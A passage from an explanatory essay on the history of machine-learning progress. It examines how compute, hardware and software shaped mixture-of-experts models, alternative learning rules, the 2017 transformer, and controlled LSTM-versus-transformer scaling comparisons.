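Here E₁(x) is the first expert's output and G₁(x) is its weight. If every weight is above zero, the computer has to run every expert, so a network with 1,000 experts needs 1,000 times as much computation as one expert. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes a gate that sets nearly all the weights to zero. The network had up to thousands of experts but ran only a handful for each example, so its number of parameters could grow much faster than the amount of computation it needed.

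That saving does not reduce memory use, because any expert may be needed for the next input. The largest 2017 model had about 137 billion parameters, most of them in experts between LSTM layers. At four bytes each, they would have filled the memory of more than 180 of the graphics cards used to train AlexNet. The design therefore needed a cluster with fast connections, and software to send each input to the right machine. Without correction, the gate also tends to keep sending inputs to the same few experts, which then improve faster and receive still more inputs, so the researchers added a new penalty for uneven use.

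Of the three cases, this one depends most clearly on large machines. But the 2017 method differed somewhat from the 1991 version because it ran only a few experts, which made a very large mixture practical.

### Learning rules that more compute did not rescue

Backpropagation had alternatives, many of them from neuroscience, and some did well in small tests. Backpropagation sends errors backwards through the same connection strengths that carried the signal forwards, and no one knows how a brain could do that. Feedback alignment sends the errors back through fixed random connections instead. Target propagation learns an approximate inverse of each layer and uses that inverse, rather than errors sent backwards, to calculate what the layer below should have produced.

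Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, compared these rules with backpropagation on three sets of images. They chose network designs that suited target propagation, then searched separately for good settings for each rule. On handwritten digits, and on small pictures in ten categories, some of the alternatives came close to backpropagation. On ImageNet, the error rates were:

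| Learning rule | Wrong on first guess | Wrong on all five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| Feedback alignment | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Target propagation (best version) | 98.3% | 94.6% |
| Random guessing | 99.9% | 99.5% |

(Even backpropagation did much worse here than in AlexNet, partly because the networks did not reuse the same numbers at every position, which a brain presumably can't do either.)

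A group with only the small datasets would have had good reason to think the alternatives were nearly as good. Small tests can therefore make a method look better than it is, as well as worse. But the ImageNet test changed both the difficulty of the task and the amount of compute, so it does not give a compute-equivalent gain at different scales. Bartunov and colleagues also warned that more careful tuning, or designs made for these rules, might narrow the gap.

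A change to the learning rule closed part of the gap within months. *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) tested sign-symmetry, in which the backward connections share only the sign, positive or negative, of the forward ones. Sign-symmetry came close to matching backpropagation on ImageNet.

Direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every layer, had problems beyond a lack of hardware. It needs a connection from each output to each unit, which for ImageNet means 1,000 extra numbers per unit, and Bartunov and colleagues ran out of memory on a 16 GB GPU. In 2022 Filipovich and colleagues used it to train transformers of several sizes and fitted scaling laws to the results. The compute it saved did not make up for the worse loss at any size.

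### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from histories like these that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that researchers go wrong because compute barely changes during a single project. Over a few years, the surest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem, but that knowledge becomes a limit as compute grows enormously over a few decades.

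The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods won a competition in the 1970s against programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, above all search and learning.

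As in the curve-fitting example, the flexible method eventually does better unless the rigid one's assumptions are correct. The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised a similar objection in *A Better Lesson* (2019), six days after Sutton's essay appeared. He pointed to convolutional networks, which reuse the same filter across the image and so build in human knowledge about images. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they wanted AlexNet to have plenty of prior knowledge because even ImageNet was too small to teach a network everything it needed.

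Sutton grants that modern vision networks use convolution and certain invariances. The defence is that these assumptions are few and weak compared with the hand-designed features they replaced. That is reasonable, but it makes the rule a matter of degree, and a researcher still has to decide which assumptions to keep.

The failed learning rules are a harder problem for Sutton's advice, because feedback alignment is also a general learning method and can use any amount of compute. Sutton recommends methods that continue to scale as compute grows, but nobody knows which ones will until someone has scaled them up. The Bitter Lesson is good advice against relying on hand-built knowledge, but it helps much less in choosing between two general methods, such as an LSTM and a transformer.

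In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that scale has worked better than the alternatives for 70 years, but asks which problems are enough like search and learning for that to continue. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton expressed doubts about large language models, the most famous recent example of scaling. He said that they use massive compute but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text, and that systems learning from their own experience might overtake them.

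### The Hardware Lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, gives more weight to the kind of computer available. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

For decades, neural networks were poorly suited to the available hardware and programming languages. Training them consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which involves many simple operations that can run at the same time. The standard processors of the period ran instructions largely in sequence and moved data through a single channel to memory. LISP and Prolog, the main languages of AI research until the mid-1990s, suited programs that apply logical rules, but writing a neural network in them was cumbersome. GPUs, which were designed for graphics, then turned out to be good at multiplying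 matrices. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognize cats, and a project a year later that did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

That comparison also supports Sutton's argument. The method worked on 16,000 cores, so unsuitable hardware made it very expensive but not impossible, and ordinary processors would eventually have become cheap enough. Hooker would presumably reply that cost determines what people try. Few groups in 2012 could use 16,000 cores, but a student could buy two graphics cards.

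Companies sometimes design chips for methods that have already proved themselves, so a method's fit with the hardware is not always luck. Google designed its TPUs this way, but the GPUs that trained AlexNet were not. Hooker argues that this practice puts unusual ideas further behind. A new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it pays off only if people use it for more than three years, so chip designers favour operations that are already popular. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design from 2017. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs, because some of its steps are not matrix multiplications.

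Sutton and Hooker partly disagree about what makes an algorithm better. A company that pays for chips by the hour has reason to prefer a method that keeps them busy. Such a method can be cheaper even if its compute-equivalent gain is 1 or less. Experiments that report both FLOP and hours can show whether a method needs fewer FLOP or keeps chips busier, but the histories of AlexNet and Google Translate can't.

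In a 2024 essay on regulating AI by training compute, Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and a model's abilities is uncertain and changing quickly, and pointed to small new models that outperform much larger old ones. In both this essay and the earlier one, the amount of compute is a poor guide to which ideas are good.

### The problem of hindsight

AlexNet, the LSTM and the mixture of experts are famous because they succeeded. To estimate how often an unpromising method improves with scale, a historian would need a list of all the methods that looked equally unpromising in 1990, including those no one tried on a large machine. No such list exists, so we can't tell whether these three successes came from ten candidates, which would be a strong reason to test old ideas on big computers, or from ten thousand, which would be a weak one.

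The waiting times also depend on which dates a historian chooses. The gap between backpropagation and AlexNet is 26 years counting from 1986, but 49 counting from 1963, the year to which Hooker traces the method. Researchers were using LSTMs to translate text by 2014, two years before Google Translate adopted them. Data, tricks and software also changed along with the machines, so none of these histories contains a scaling curve. For example, nobody in 2012 gave AlexNet's rivals the same compute to see how far they would improve.

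Methods that never found suitable hardware are the hardest to count, because no later success shows that they were good ideas. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough to build it. Hooker notes that engineers had to rediscover its main ideas a century later. Babbage's design is famous today largely because electronic computers showed that those ideas worked. Capsule networks run slowly on GPUs, but that doesn't show whether they are a poor idea or a good one without the right chip.

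## The historical record of the 2017 transformer

The transformer's history is easier to check than AlexNet's, because its inventors published what hardware they used, how long training took and an estimate of the compute used to train each rival system. They also included a note on who did what, and several of them have since described the work in interviews.

### The parts that already existed

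Most of the transformer's parts, including attention, came from earlier work. Early neural translators compressed the whole source sentence into one list of numbers, from which a second network wrote the translation. They translated long sentences badly. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio instead kept the first network's state at every source word. Before writing each word, the second network took a new weighted average of those states. On an English-to-French test, this change raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. Both models trained on the same data for about five days. A phrase-based system still scored higher, at 33.3, but the new model no longer got worse on sentences of 50 words or more. The new model was still a recurrent network, with attention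 added to it.

Two years later Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, did without recurrence on a simpler task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their network used attention to match words across the two sentences, compared the matches and added up the results. With 382,000 parameters it got 86.3% of the answers right, the same as an LSTM-based network with 3.4 million. Because it ignored word order, it wrongly concluded from a sentence about horses pulling a carriage with a dog in it that a dog was pulling the horses. Letting the words within each sentence attend to one another raised the score to 86.8%. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the four researchers, later proposed the transformer.

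Neither result required a large machine. Parikh and colleagues trained each version on a single computer with ten threads. So attention looked useful even in small tests, and the open question in 2016 was whether it could replace recurrence in a task like translation, where word order always matters.

The transformer's other parts made deep networks easier to train. Google's LSTM translator already had residual connections, which Kaiming He and colleagues had introduced for image recognition. Layer normalization, from 2016, rescales the numbers at each position so that their average and spread stay steady from layer to layer. Dropout predates Adam, an update rule from 2015 that gives each parameter its own step size, based on running averages of its recent gradients and of their squares.

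A close relative of attention dates from the early 1990s, when Jürgen Schmidhuber designed networks in which one part continually rewrites the connection strengths, or fast weights, of another. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that this is nearly the same as attention without the softmax. In that case the output for a query q is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by the match between its key and q, and the sum can be rearranged:

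v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q

The bracket on the right is a table of fixed size, and each new word adds one term to it. With keys of length d, the table can hold at most d pairs before they interfere with one another, which would be 64 pairs for each attention operation in the 2017 design. The softmax prevents this rearrangement, so a transformer has to keep every key and value, and its memory grows with the text. The fast-weight networks are therefore closer precursors of some later transformer variants than of the 2017 design. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the question, but the algebra is easy to check. In any case, a computer from the time of the fast-weight networks, doing ten million operations a second, would have needed about 10,000 years for the smaller of the two main 2017 training runs.

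Vaswani and colleagues added a complete translation system with no recurrence or convolution. They also introduced several attention operations running side by side, the division by √d, and a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to mark word positions.

### Why recurrence left accelerators idle

For each word, an LSTM layer multiplies two lists of numbers by tables of learned weights. One list represents the word, and the other is the state left by the previous word. The computer can do the first multiplication for all the words at once, but the second can't start until the previous word's step has finished. Training also goes through the same steps in reverse to calculate the gradient, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that this pass is just as hard to run in parallel. Training on a text of 1,000 words therefore takes about 2,000 steps in sequence, however many chips are available.

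A transformer layer processes all positions in the training text in parallel, using a few large matrix multiplications. The first ones produce the queries, keys and values, the next two compute attention, and the last ones pass every position through the same small network.

Vaswani and colleagues compared the types of layer for a text of n positions, each represented by d numbers:

| Type of layer | Operations | Steps in sequence | Longest path between two positions |
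|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | n²d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | nd² | n | n |
| Convolutional (filter width k) | knd² | constant | log n (base k) |

For a sentence of 25 tokens (n) and a width of 512 (d), a self-attention layer needs about n²d, or 320,000, operations. A recurrent layer needs about nd², or 6.6 million, which is roughly twenty times as many. The two counts are equal at 512 tokens, and attention needs more operations for longer texts.

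The n²d figure covers only the mixing of positions. A full transformer layer also computes the queries, keys and values and runs the small network, which takes about 12d² multiplications per word. A standard LSTM layer takes about 8d². For ordinary sentences, a transformer layer therefore does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as an LSTM layer of the same width. Its advantage has to come from the other two columns. It spends less time waiting, and the shorter path between distant words makes the connection between them easier to learn.

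### Cheap arithmetic and expensive data

In *AI Transformed*, an interview in The Batch, Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, said LSTMs frustrated him because of the time spent moving data. Chips do arithmetic quickly, but fetching numbers from memory is slow. He said that a chip multiplying a single list of numbers by a table of weights spends 99% of the time reading the table.

In 2017 the team used NVIDIA's P100 GPU, which it estimated could do 9.5 trillion operations a second. The chip could read about 730 billion bytes a second from memory, or 180 billion four-byte numbers, so it could do about 52 operations for each number it read. Multiplying one list by a table of weights uses each weight for only two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip would be calculating about 4% of the time and waiting for data the rest.

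The remedy is to process many examples together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it many times. With 26 lists at a time, a P100 would be fully busy. But training has to store intermediate results for every word until the gradient calculation, and these fill the memory. In the 2017 runs, each GPU handled about 3,100 source tokens at a time. Within that limit, an LSTM could process about 125 sentences of 25 tokens side by side, which is more than enough, but only three texts of 1,000 tokens, which would hold the chip to at most 12% of its speed. A transformer can process all 3,100 positions together in either case. *FiDO* (2022) also notes that the length of the text effectively multiplies the batch size in training.

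Memory traffic explains the transformer's advantage on long texts better than its advantage on the short sentences of the translation tests. On short sentences, a bigger problem for the LSTM was that each step involves several small operations, with a delay every time the GPU starts one.

Delays of this kind can give a method without sequential steps an advantage that grows with the speed of the machine. Suppose the arithmetic for one batch takes 10 seconds on a slow machine, and the 2,000 sequential steps each add a delay of 20 microseconds. The delays add up to 0.04 seconds, or 0.4% of the total, which a researcher would hardly notice. On a machine 1,000 times faster, the arithmetic takes 0.01 seconds. If the delays stay the same, the batch takes 0.05 seconds. A method without the sequential steps would look 0.4% faster on the first machine and five times as fast on the second.

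This effect has limits. If researchers use the faster machine to train a much wider network, each step contains more arithmetic and the delays matter less. They can also spread a batch of separate sentences over many chips, whether they are training LSTMs or transformers. The transformer's advantage is largest when texts are long or when researchers want an answer quickly. Because this advantage is in hours, it can't account for the transformer's widening gain over LSTMs in experiments that measure compute in FLOP.

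Better software reduced the delays too. Appleyard, Kočiský and Blunsom (*Optimizing Performance of Recurrent Neural Networks on GPUs*, 2016) made recurrent networks about ten times faster than a simple implementation by merging small operations into larger ones and running independent operations at the same time, including steps in different layers. NVIDIA built these methods into its standard library. *Demystifying Parallel and Distributed Deep Learning* (2018) also describes persistent recurrent networks, a technique for keeping GPUs busy when batches are small and texts are long. Researchers and NVIDIA had therefore worked on making the LSTM fast, so it did not lose for lack of good code.

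### The 2017 results and their cost

Vaswani and colleagues trained all their models on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. The base model had 65 million parameters and took 12 hours to train, and the big model had 213 million and took three and a half days. They trained and tested both models on English-to-German translation, using 4.5 million sentence pairs for training, and on English-to-French, using 36 million. The table gives BLEU scores and estimated training compute for some of the systems they compared. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

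| System | German BLEU | German FLOP | French BLEU | French FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LSTM | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| LSTM with mixture of experts | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
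| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The base model won easily on German but lost on French to every rival in the table, all of which had used at least 36 times as much compute. The big model's French score is uncertain because the paper's abstract and results table give 41.8, but its body text gives 41.0. The lower score would put the model slightly below the ConvS2S ensemble.

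Facebook's ConvS2S, like the transformer, processes all positions of a training text in parallel. The base transformer still beat it at English-to-German translation with about a third of the compute, so fitting the hardware doesn't fully explain the transformer's advantage. Convolution needs more layers to connect distant words, which may have contributed to the difference, but the two systems also differed in many other ways.

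The team estimated compute by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by the speed of each:

12 hours × 3,600 seconds × 8 GPUs × 9.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP

Three and a half days of training comes to 2.3 × 10^19 operations. The same method gives 1.4 × 10^20 for Google's LSTM, which trained for six days on 96 K80 GPUs at 2.8 trillion operations a second each.

This method counts all the arithmetic the chips could have done, including while they were idle. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives the arithmetic they actually did. Each training step covered about 25,000 source and 25,000 target tokens, and each parameter was used on roughly one of the two sets. The base model trained for 100,000 steps and the big one for 300,000, which gives about 1.0 × 10^18 and 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. These totals are 30% and 42% of the published estimates, so the big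 model seems to have kept the chips busier. If the rival models' chips were idle for an even larger share of the time, part of the transformer's lead in the table comes from better use of the chips rather than less arithmetic.

Sanderson and colleagues used this table to estimate the transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times. The lower figure compares the base model with the ConvS2S ensemble on German (which they label French), and the upper figure compares the big model with the same kind of ensemble on French. But an ensemble requires training many models to gain about one BLEU point. Compared with the best competing single model, the LSTM with a mixture of experts, the ratio of training compute is about 6 on German and 5 on French. These ratios are closer to lower limits, because the transformer also scored higher. Nobody knows how much more compute a single LSTM would have needed to reach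 a BLEU score of 28.4, or whether it could have.

The team also trained 18 variants of the base model, most of them with one setting changed, and tested them on a separate set of German translations, where the base model scored 25.8. This was an ablation study in a loose sense, since most of the changes adjusted a part instead of removing it. The score fell to 24.9 with one attention operation per layer instead of eight, and to 25.4 with 32. It fell to 23.7 with two layers instead of six, and to 24.6 without dropout. Learned position markers scored 25.7, almost the same as the base model's sines and cosines.

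Bigger versions mostly scored higher, which fits a design that improves with scale, but the table has no LSTMs of the same sizes for comparison. No variant restored recurrence or removed residual connections, layer normalization or Adam, so the study doesn't show which of the inherited parts the transformer needed.

### Prototypes and software

*The Fateful Eight* (Levy, 2024), an article based on interviews with all eight inventors, reports that Uszkoreit began thinking about replacing recurrence around 2014. His colleagues on the 2016 attention work were content to use it in Google's products, so he had to find new collaborators. Illia Polosukhin was interested because his team needed to answer search questions within milliseconds. Uszkoreit, Polosukhin and Ashish Vaswani wrote a design document and built the first models.

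These prototypes did as well as the best alternatives to LSTMs, but no better than LSTMs themselves. Shazeer then overheard some of the team discussing the idea in a corridor, joined them and wrote his own version of the code, which did much better. The team spent the weeks before the May 2017 conference deadline trying combinations of components and taking them out again. Aidan Gomez, an intern on the project, recalled odd results that turned out to come from a mistake in the masking. According to NVIDIA, Llion Jones said at a 2024 panel that the team had begun removing parts to see how much worse the model would get, and was surprised when it got better.

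After seven years, people tend to remember events as a neat story, and most of the inventors were by then running companies built on transformers. But their accounts fit the 2017 note on contributions, which credits Shazeer with the scaled attention, the parallel attention operations and the position markers, and Niki Parmar with designing, tuning and testing "countless model variants". If the accounts are right, the basic idea on good hardware was not enough to beat an LSTM, and a team that stopped at the first prototype could honestly have reported a negative result.

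Software made it practical to try so many variants. A framework such as TensorFlow computes the gradients for any new design (automatic differentiation) and runs the heavy computation through matrix multiplication libraries that engineers have tuned for each chip. With handwritten code like AlexNet's, changing the network could require writing new code for both the prediction and the gradient.

These libraries also influenced the design. Bahdanau and colleagues had scored each pair of words with a small neural network, a method known as additive attention. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied queries by keys instead. They noted that the two methods need similar amounts of computation in theory, but that multiplication is much faster in practice because it can use the libraries' tuned code.

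The team's own library, Tensor2Tensor, ran on top of TensorFlow. *Tensor2Tensor for Neural Machine Translation* (Vaswani, Bengio and colleagues, 2018) describes how the library separated the dataset, the choice of chips, the settings, the model and the training loop, so that a researcher could change the model without changing the other parts. The same code could usually run on CPUs, GPUs or TPUs. The 2017 note credits the library, largely the work of Łukasz Kaiser and Gomez, with "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research", though no one measured how large these gains were.

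### Google's capacity for experiments

Running eight GPUs for three and a half days uses 672 GPU-hours. The 18 variants would have taken about 1,700 more if each ran as long as the base model. The team did not publish the total for all its trials, but other work at Google Brain at the same time gives an idea of how much compute was available there.

Three months before the transformer paper, Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) published *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, a comparison of recurrent translation models that used more than 250,000 GPU-hours. They used K40 and K80 GPUs, which were slower than the P100s used to train the transformer. At the speeds Vaswani and colleagues assumed for the K40 and K80, the total comes to between 2.5 and 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP, enough to train the big transformer 110 to 145 times. The experiments compared settings such as the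 number of layers and the type of recurrent cell, and every network tested was recurrent.

They used so much compute partly because they ran each experiment four times from different random starting values. For most designs, the scores varied by 0.3 BLEU or less. But for their best deep networks with residual connections, only one run in four trained successfully. A group with enough compute for only one run would probably have concluded that the design didn't work.

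One of their results bears directly on the transformer. They compared additive attention with the cheaper multiplication for keys of different lengths:

| Length of keys | Multiplication | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22.0 | 22.2 |
| 256 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 512 | 21.8 | 22.5 |
| about 1,024 | 18.2 | 22.1 |

With long keys, dot-product attention did much worse. Vaswani and colleagues cite this work and suggest a cause. If the numbers in a query and a key of length d are random with a spread of 1, their dot product is a sum of d terms and has a spread of √d, which is 32 when d is 1,024. If two words have scores 32 apart, the softmax gives practically all the weight to one of them. A small change in the scores then barely changes the weights, so the network gets almost no gradient to learn from. Dividing the scores by √d reduces the difference to 1, and the weights become 73% and 27%.

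Without that division, a small experiment would have shown no problem, while a larger one would have suggested that the method does not scale. Britz and colleagues had enough compute to find the failure, which a single division fixed. This is the clearest sign in the record that a large budget for experiments contributed to the transformer, although the transformer team may also have run into the problem in its own tests.

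The time and computing needed for experiments affected what other groups tried. Wu and colleagues wrote that slow training had held back both experiments and innovation in neural translation. Britz and colleagues wrote that the amount of computing required kept researchers to well-established designs. The transformer eased this problem for its successors. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Edunov and colleagues (2018) matched the transformer's English-to-German result in under five hours on eight GPUs, using less precise numbers and larger batches. On 128 GPUs, they set a record of 29.3 BLEU in 85 minutes.

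### Could it have been built earlier?

Eight GPUs was a small number even in 2017. Google had used 96 for its LSTM translator a year earlier. The size of the final run therefore did not keep other groups from inventing the transformer. Ilya Sutskever has since used the transformer as an example to argue that research does not need the largest machines.

The base model could have been trained on AlexNet's hardware. Counting the arithmetic actually performed, it took about twice as many FLOP as AlexNet, so Krizhevsky's two graphics cards might have trained it in 11 or 12 days. Training with Adam requires storing four numbers per parameter (the parameter, its gradient and two averages). For the base model, these take up about 1 GB, which would have fit on a 3 GB card. The big model would have needed 3.4 GB for these numbers, before storing any intermediate results, and nearly four months of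 training.

But a team in 2012 would have had to find the design first. Repeating just the 18 published variants on Krizhevsky's machine would have taken about seven months, and masking mistakes and failed combinations would have added to that. The team would also have had no attention mechanism for translation to build on, and no Adam, residual connections, layer normalization or TensorFlow. Nobody has tested the 2017 design with all of these missing, so it is hard to say which absence would have made it fail.

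It is much easier to imagine the transformer appearing around 2015 or 2016. At the speeds Vaswani and colleagues assumed, eight K40 GPUs, a model from 2013, would have trained the base transformer in about 31 hours. By 2015, attention was known and Adam had been published. Hardware would have slowed a team down by a factor of two or three, which suggests that the missing pieces were mostly the decision to drop recurrence and the patience to make it work. Other groups were close, as three earlier designs that Vaswani and colleagues cite, including ConvS2S, had used convolution to avoid sequential steps.

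Shazeer does not seem to think the transformer was indispensable. On the 2024 panel he compared recurrent networks to the steam engine, and said people could have carried out the industrial revolution with steam but that it would have been a pain.

### Other chips

The type of chip probably mattered more than the number of chips. Uszkoreit wrote in 2017 that the transformer suited GPUs and TPUs, which are good at parallel work, and trained up to ten times faster. On a processor that runs one instruction after another, the transformer would have lost most of that speed advantage while still doing more arithmetic per layer than an LSTM. It might still have outperformed the LSTM by learning more from the same data, but fewer people would have had a reason to try it. Hooker makes a similar argument in "The Hardware Lottery", that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware.

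Software can also tie a method to particular chips. *The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023), which Hooker co-wrote, tested a little over 60 functions from each of three frameworks on a GPU and a TPU. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions and 29% of the TensorFlow ones failed at least some of their tests, compared with only about 3% in JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and nearly a second on the TPU. Popular functions did no better than rare ones.

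These figures probably exaggerate the difficulty of moving a finished transformer between chips, because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications and a few other common operations. PyTorch's standard convolution was only 1.5 times slower on the TPU. Unusual functions matter more when researchers are still searching for a design. If a new variant needs five functions and each has an independent 29% chance of failing, all five will work only 18% of the time. A team using poorly supported chips could have run the final transformer but might have struggled to discover it. The study tested software from 2022 and 2023, so it is only indirect evidence about 2017.

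Even on GPUs, the transformer's good fit is limited to training. When the model writes, it has to read all its weights again for each token, just as an LSTM does. Shazeer analysed this in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019). For b texts of length n and a network of width d, the ratio of numbers read to operations performed is roughly

n/d + 1/b

A ratio near 1 means that the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. Writing many texts at once shrinks the second term but not the first, because each text has its own keys and values. Shazeer solved this by having all the attention operations in a layer share one set of keys and values. With eight operations, this cuts the reading of keys and values to an eighth.

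CPUs have the same problem. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) calculates that a transformer writing text on a CPU performs at most four operations for each byte it reads, even with weights compressed to half a byte each. The CPU could perform 20 in the time it takes to read one byte, so at least four-fifths of its arithmetic capacity goes unused. The paper proposes redesigning the network around the CPU.

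Engineers have kept changing the transformer to fit the hardware, including hardware it suited badly. This suggests that it could have worked on more than one kind of chip. But they did this work after 2017, when they already knew the design was worth the effort. If the first version had trained slowly on the available machines, they might never have had a reason to start.

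## Controlled experiments: LSTMs against transformers

Researchers have to train LSTMs and transformers on the same data at a range of sizes to find out whether the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The scores of the 2017 translation systems are not enough to show this, because those systems differed in too many ways.

### Early comparisons on text and speech

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on 1,024-token passages from the web and recorded the loss at each position. The LSTMs did as well as transformers with the same number of parameters at the start of a passage, but worse on later tokens, where their fixed-size memory should limit them. The transformer's lead therefore depends on how long the test passages are.

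This comparison used models with equal numbers of parameters, and the ranking can change when models are given equal compute instead. For example, transformers that reuse the same parameters in several layers did slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse for the same compute, because they do more arithmetic with each parameter.

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) compared LSTMs and transformers on speech, using 23,000 hours of voice commands and questions recorded in homes. The networks predicted the next few hundredths of a second of sound. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but the transformers' loss fell faster with compute, with an exponent of 0.197 against 0.167. Halving the loss above the floor took 34 times as much compute for transformers and 64 times as much for LSTMs.

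If both trends continue, the transformer eventually overtakes the LSTM, and from then on its gain grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each tenfold increase in its own compute. But Droppo and Elibol describe a single learning-rate schedule for all their models. Larger networks usually need lower rates, so some of the difference in slope could come from tuning.

### Three networks on the same text

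Gundlach and colleagues ran the most direct test on text. They trained three designs on the same collection of web pages, with the same tokens:

- A modern transformer, with the standard components of the early 2020s.
- A "retro" transformer, which reverts four of those components to early versions. These are the position markers, the activation function, the type and placement of normalization, and the schedule for lowering the learning rate.
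- An LSTM with one layer, mostly following a strong recipe from 2017.

The transformers had from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. Every model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, in passages of 128 tokens. For each design, the team tried eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes in short runs, then fitted a formula for the best rate at any size. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

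They then fitted a scaling law to the best losses of each design:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

| Network | A | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The modern transformer reached a loss of 5.3 with about 10^15 FLOP, and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much. At a lower loss, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. The team extrapolates that the LSTM would need 77 times as much at the compute budgets of 2017, which were well beyond anything they trained. With these exponents, this ratio grows by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

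Replacing the LSTM with a transformer accounted for most of the change in slope, and the training rule made little difference. A transformer trained with plain gradient descent and momentum scaled about as well as one trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, although its training was less stable.

### The extrapolation to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023, and added a calculated gain from dividing compute better between parameters and tokens. The gains multiply, so a fair way to compare their contributions is by logarithms:

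| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing parameters and tokens | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | |

The fitted curves give a similar total directly. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the modern transformer's loss would be about 2.66. An LSTM would need 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP to reach that loss, about 3,600 times as much. Rounding in the published exponents is enough to explain the difference from 3,360.

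Gundlach and colleagues gave the total as 6,930 in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, then roughly halved it in their November 2026 revision. Both figures are below the 22,000 that a well-known statistical study had estimated for the same period.

No one trained the "early transformer" in the first row. It is the retro transformer with its results adjusted, by calculation, to what they would have been under Kaplan and colleagues' advice for dividing compute. That advice and the later Chinchilla rule lead to very different models at 2023 budgets. In the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, Kaplan's rule sets the number of parameters N and of tokens D as

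N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, that means about 50 billion parameters but only 43 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. The Chinchilla law predicts the loss of any such combination:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For the Kaplan-style model, the parameter term is 0.09 and the token term is 0.43, so nearly all the avoidable loss comes from having too little text. Under the same law, the best split is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. A model with the best split for its budget would match the Kaplan-style model's loss with only 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The ratio of the two budgets is the 3.7 in the table. The same calculation gives a gain of almost exactly 1 at 10^19 FLOP and about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP.

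### Why separate gains do not multiply

In another set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues removed later improvements one at a time from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters to measure what each contributed. Going back to an older activation function multiplied the compute needed by 1.17, and going back to the 2017 position markers multiplied it by 1.44. Moving the normalization from before each operation to after it multiplied it by 1.87. The learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

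Multiplying the separate estimates for the four reverted components predicts that the modern transformer is 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33 times. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the separate estimates predict a 21.7-fold gain in efficiency, while the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

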